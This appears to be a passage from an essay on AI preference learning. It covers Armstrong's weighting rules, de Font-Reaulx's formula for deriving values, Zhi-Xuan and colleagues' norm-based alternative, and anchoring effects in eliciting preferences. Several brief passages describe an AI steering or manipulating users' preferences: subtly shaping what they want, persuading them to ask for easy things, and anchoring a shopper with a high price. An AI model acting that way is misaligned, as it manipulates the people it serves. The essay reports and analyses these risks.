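Suppose the smoker's pleasure in cigarettes has a weight of 5 and their concern for their health a weight of 4, so the sum favours smoking. Suppose the smoker also wishes they cared less about cigarettes. If this wish halves the first weight under the rules, the sum favours quitting by 4 to 2.5. If it reduces that weight by only a tenth, smoking still wins by 4.5 to 4. Nothing in the smoker's head determines which rule is right. Armstrong hopes such details won't matter much, because a strong preference against some disaster would count against any sum that led to it. That may protect people from catastrophes, but it doesn't settle whether to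 help the smoker quit. The rules are also unfinished. In *Full toy model for preference learning*, Armstrong tries them on a simple agent with contradictory preferences and suspects there is a cleaner way to combine them.

Constructed preferences cause trouble earlier, when the system collects its material. Armstrong knows that a question can create a preference, so he would use only short hypothetical questions that disturb the person as little as possible. But even a question as short as "Would you pay $56 for this keyboard?" was enough to influence the price people would pay. One reader objected that before anyone asks him about tea and coffee, he has no mental picture of the choice and so no preference to find. Armstrong answered that the reader's tastes and his general liking for pleasure would still determine his preference. This answer works only if the reader clearly likes one drink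 better.

Armstrong has also suggested that if the resulting function were safe enough, an AI system might subtly steer people's preferences towards it, since people tend to rebel when a machine tells them what they want. Their later agreement would then not be evidence that the function was right.

### Inferring values from other values

Some preferences are easy to predict even though nobody has expressed them. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight, although he has never met the cousin or seen how they react to scorpions. He argues that such predictions are possible because people want most things for the sake of something more basic, in this case health, and that they would be impossible if human values were a long list of unrelated items. Given a person's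 basic values and their beliefs about cause and effect, an AI system could therefore work out many of their other values.

His formula for the value of an outcome o is

$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_i \text{Impact}(o, x_i)$$

where r is how much the person values o for itself, and Impact is how much o changes the expected value of some other outcome x. His example is Miriam, who gets a flu vaccination. Suppose she values having flu at −100 and not having it at 0, and believes that the vaccine reduces her risk from 20 to 5 per cent. The impact is −5 − (−20) = 15. If she dislikes the injection itself by 3 points, the vaccination is worth 12 to her. If she learned that she was already immune, it would be worth −3, and she wouldn't want it. An observer that had simply learned "Miriam likes vaccinations" might book her another one.

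The method works less well for values that people hold without a reason. De Font-Reaulx gives Liverpool scoring as an example of something people value. A fan might explain this by the joy of winning and the conversation at work the next day. But if an assistant offered the same joy and conversation through Everton's victories, the fan would probably refuse. That leaves r, the wish for Liverpool to win. Nothing else the fan values would have predicted Liverpool rather than Everton, so although the formula has a place for this wish, it provides no way to infer it. Once the observer has learned it, though, many other values follow, such as hoping that an injured striker recovers before Saturday.

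De Font-Reaulx quotes Hume, who observed that people can say why they want exercise and health but not why they hate pain, so he accepts that the chain of reasons ends somewhere. His argument shows that an observer can derive a long list of values from a shorter one, but not how short the shorter list is, and his confidence about the scorpion depends on nearly everyone caring about health. If the strength of a basic value depends on how someone asks about it, every value derived from it will depend on that too.

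The method can also reveal which belief supports a value. De Font-Reaulx imagines a person who values smoking only because they wrongly believe it is harmless. He leaves open whether an AI system should help them smoke.

### Norms for an assistant

Armstrong and de Font-Reaulx both assign a single number to every outcome. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, think this misrepresents some choices. Their example is someone who can stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty, or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may prefer neither option without finding them equally good. A standard test is to add $100 to one option. If the two were exactly equal, the person would now prefer the one with the extra money, but they may well still prefer neither. Single numbers can't represent this, because having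 no preference would mean the two numbers were equal, and the $100 would then make one larger.

On one account, people make decisions in three steps. They judge the options separately by each value that matters, such as freedom or security, weigh these judgments against one another as far as they can, and then choose. A preference results from this process, so an AI system that learned only preferences would miss the reasons that determine how those preferences extend to new cases.

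Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still see a use for reward functions in narrow tasks, such as writing code, where people are willing to trade one value against another. They propose that a general assistant should instead follow norms for what a good assistant does, and that the people affected should negotiate these norms. One of their reasons is that a system rewarded for satisfying its users across many situations has an incentive to persuade them to ask for things that are easy to provide. Constructed preferences make this easier because the system could create a convenient preference by asking a particular question, without having to overcome an existing one.

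Negotiations also consist of questions and answers, so the wording could affect which norms people agree on. But people who negotiate can hear one another's reasons and change their minds, which the students with high social security numbers had no chance to do. People negotiating may also agree that an assistant shouldn't exploit an arbitrary first price, even if none of them knows what a keyboard is worth to them.

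### What an observer can still learn

Preference inference can still work where different ways of asking lead to the same answer. Hardly any wording would persuade people that they want an injury, a scorpion in the bedroom or no lunch. The students agreed on how the keyboard compared with the trackball, whatever their social security numbers. A smoker who says they want to quit, throws away cigarettes and risks money on passing a nicotine test has given the same answer in three ways. The wish to quit conflicts with a craving, but the smoker didn't make it up to answer a question.

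Exact prices are much less reliable, and so are rankings of options that are nearly equal or that someone has never considered. This affects the comparisons that developers use to train chatbots. Someone picking the better of two similar answers may form a preference only while comparing them, and might have formed the opposite one if they had scored each answer separately. The Bradley–Terry model would still treat the result as a noisy report of pre-existing scores.

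Developers can test whether a preference is settled by randomly giving people different versions of a question. This tells them more than asking the same person the same question again, because people remember their first answer and try to be consistent with it. If the answers don't depend on the version, people probably already had the preference. If the answers do vary, it would be more accurate to record a range, such as "somewhere between $16 and $56".

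A shopping assistant could then rely on the shopper's preference for the keyboard over the trackball and look for a low price. If it first asked whether she would pay $90 for the keyboard, she might name a higher limit than she otherwise would have, and stand by it the next time she bought one.
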